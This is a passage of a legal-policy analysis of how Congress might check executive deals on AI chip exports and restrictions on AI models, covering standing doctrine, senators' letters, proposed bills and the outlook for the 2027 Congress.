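Congress can pass a law that gives people outside these deals a right to sue, but the Constitution still requires them to show a real injury. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) illustrates this limit. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a service that compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, couldn't buy a car in his own name because the dealer's report said he was a possible match.

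Ramirez sued TransUnion for himself and 8,184 others under a statute that requires credit reporting companies to take reasonable care over accuracy. TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports on 1,853 of these people, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only those 1,853 could recover damages for the inaccurate reports. TransUnion had broken the same law in handling the other 6,332 files, but nobody outside the company had seen the false alerts during the period in question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that people who have suffered no concrete harm have no standing to sue.

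Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought a person whose own legal rights a company has violated should be able to sue without proving further harm. He distinguished such violations from breaches of a duty owed to the whole public. Even on his view, Congress probably couldn't let every citizen challenge every AI deal.

Suppose Congress says that "any person" may sue over a permit for late music in a federal park. The woman whose bedroom faces the café already had standing, and the law now also gives her a clear right to sue. The man 500 miles away still can't sue, because he has no injury.

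Congress can still do a lot for people who do have an injury:

- It can name competitors, customers and states that lose money because of a deal as people who may sue, so that judges don't have to ask whether an older statute was meant to protect them.
- It can say that courts may review a deal even if the President made it, which the APA does not allow. To avoid a clash over ordering the President to do something, the law could direct the case against the officials who carry out the deal.
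- It can remove the exemption that keeps the Commerce Department's export licences out of APA review.
- It can start the time limit when the government publishes the final terms. That would prevent a dispute like the one over TikTok.
- It can say when an agency must enforce a law and let injured people ask a court to order it, although *United States v. Texas* leaves some doubt about whether that would work.

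Congress could help people who have not lost money by giving them a right to information. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted a pro-Israel lobbying group to disclose its donors and spending, and the Supreme Court held that they suffered a real injury when they were denied information a statute entitled them to. *TransUnion* did not overrule that decision. If Congress required agencies to publish every AI deal, a safety group that needed unpublished terms could probably sue to obtain them. The group would still need another plaintiff to challenge the deal itself.

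Congress could also copy the False Claims Act and assign private people a share of the government's claim against a company, but this would work only if the company owed the government money.

### Letters and bills about the AI deals

Under Republican control, Congress has mostly responded to the chip deals with letters, most of which officials have no legal duty to answer. Four days after Trump announced the 15 percent payment in August 2025, six Democratic senators asked who had negotiated it, how the government would calculate it and where the money would go. Nextgov's *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025) reports that they also quoted the statutory ban on licence fees.

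Members of Congress sent more letters after Trump approved H200 sales that December. Seven Democratic senators asked Lutnick for the "specific statutory authorities" for the 25 percent charge and a list of his meetings with Jensen Huang (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asked for a briefing (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*). On 12 January 2026, House members wrote that the charge was "likely illegal" and gave officials a financial reason to approve too many chips (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026).

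Two days later Trump signed the proclamation that turned the charge into an import duty with a statutory basis. The letters may have had nothing to do with that, since Nvidia's lawyer also doubted that the first version was legal. But if they did influence officials, they didn't stop the payments and made them harder to challenge.

In a tougher letter of 23 March 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to pause and review all licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Prosecutors had just charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to send China about $510 million of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

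Banks and Warren also asked Lutnick to determine whether Nvidia's leaders had made "materially false or misleading" statements about smuggling, and whether those statements had influenced licensing decisions. In May 2025 Huang had told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The senators noted that Singapore was already investigating possible diversion. The investigation makes his statement look wrong, but it doesn't prove he knew it was. The letter did not stop the sales, which rose sharply later in the year.

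Members have also proposed laws to restrict chip exports. The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced that December, would stop the Commerce Department for 30 months from approving exports to China of chips as powerful as the H200. Neither bill appears to have become law, and the H200 exports of 2026 went ahead under the administration's own rules.

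Other proposals concern the government's control over new AI models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company did not bring a legal challenge, and in July officials reportedly approved a wider release.

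The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that Congress should let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only if it discloses the decision and courts can review it. The liberal think tank also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. It calls two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Neither appears to have passed.

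Disclosure and court review would help a company that objects to a restriction. They would do less for outsiders when the company agrees, as OpenAI did, unless Congress also specified which outsiders could sue. Under *Chadha*, Congress could override a restriction only if the President signed the override or two-thirds of each chamber backed it. Congress would have more control if restrictions expired after, say, 60 days unless it voted to approve them.

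### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. They will decide which hearings to hold and will have the votes to issue subpoenas. Warren is in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee, and Gregory Meeks the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both committees oversee export controls, so they can subpoena answers to questions that officials could ignore in 2025.

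The best guide to what the Democrats will investigate is their letters, which cover the legal basis for the chip payments, Huang's access to officials and whether Nvidia misled anyone about smuggling. Sydney Kamlager-Dove has promised to investigate the Emirati chip deal. The Center for American Progress wants the new Congress to make hearings on the restrictions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 one of its first tasks. A committee could also call in the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment and ask for the contracts they are due to have signed with auditors by 31 December.

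The two chambers could authorise a joint lawsuit over the Intel purchase without the President's approval. They could also add riders to spending bills and refuse to pass the bills without them. Trump would then have to sign or risk a shutdown, but Democrats would share the blame for one.

Trump can veto any bill that would ban licence payments, open export decisions to court review or let outsiders challenge a deal. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate before they reach him. Democrats will need Republican support both to pass such a bill and to override a veto. Some Republicans, such as Banks and Moolenaar, have questioned chip sales to China, but voting to override their own party's President would be a much bigger step.
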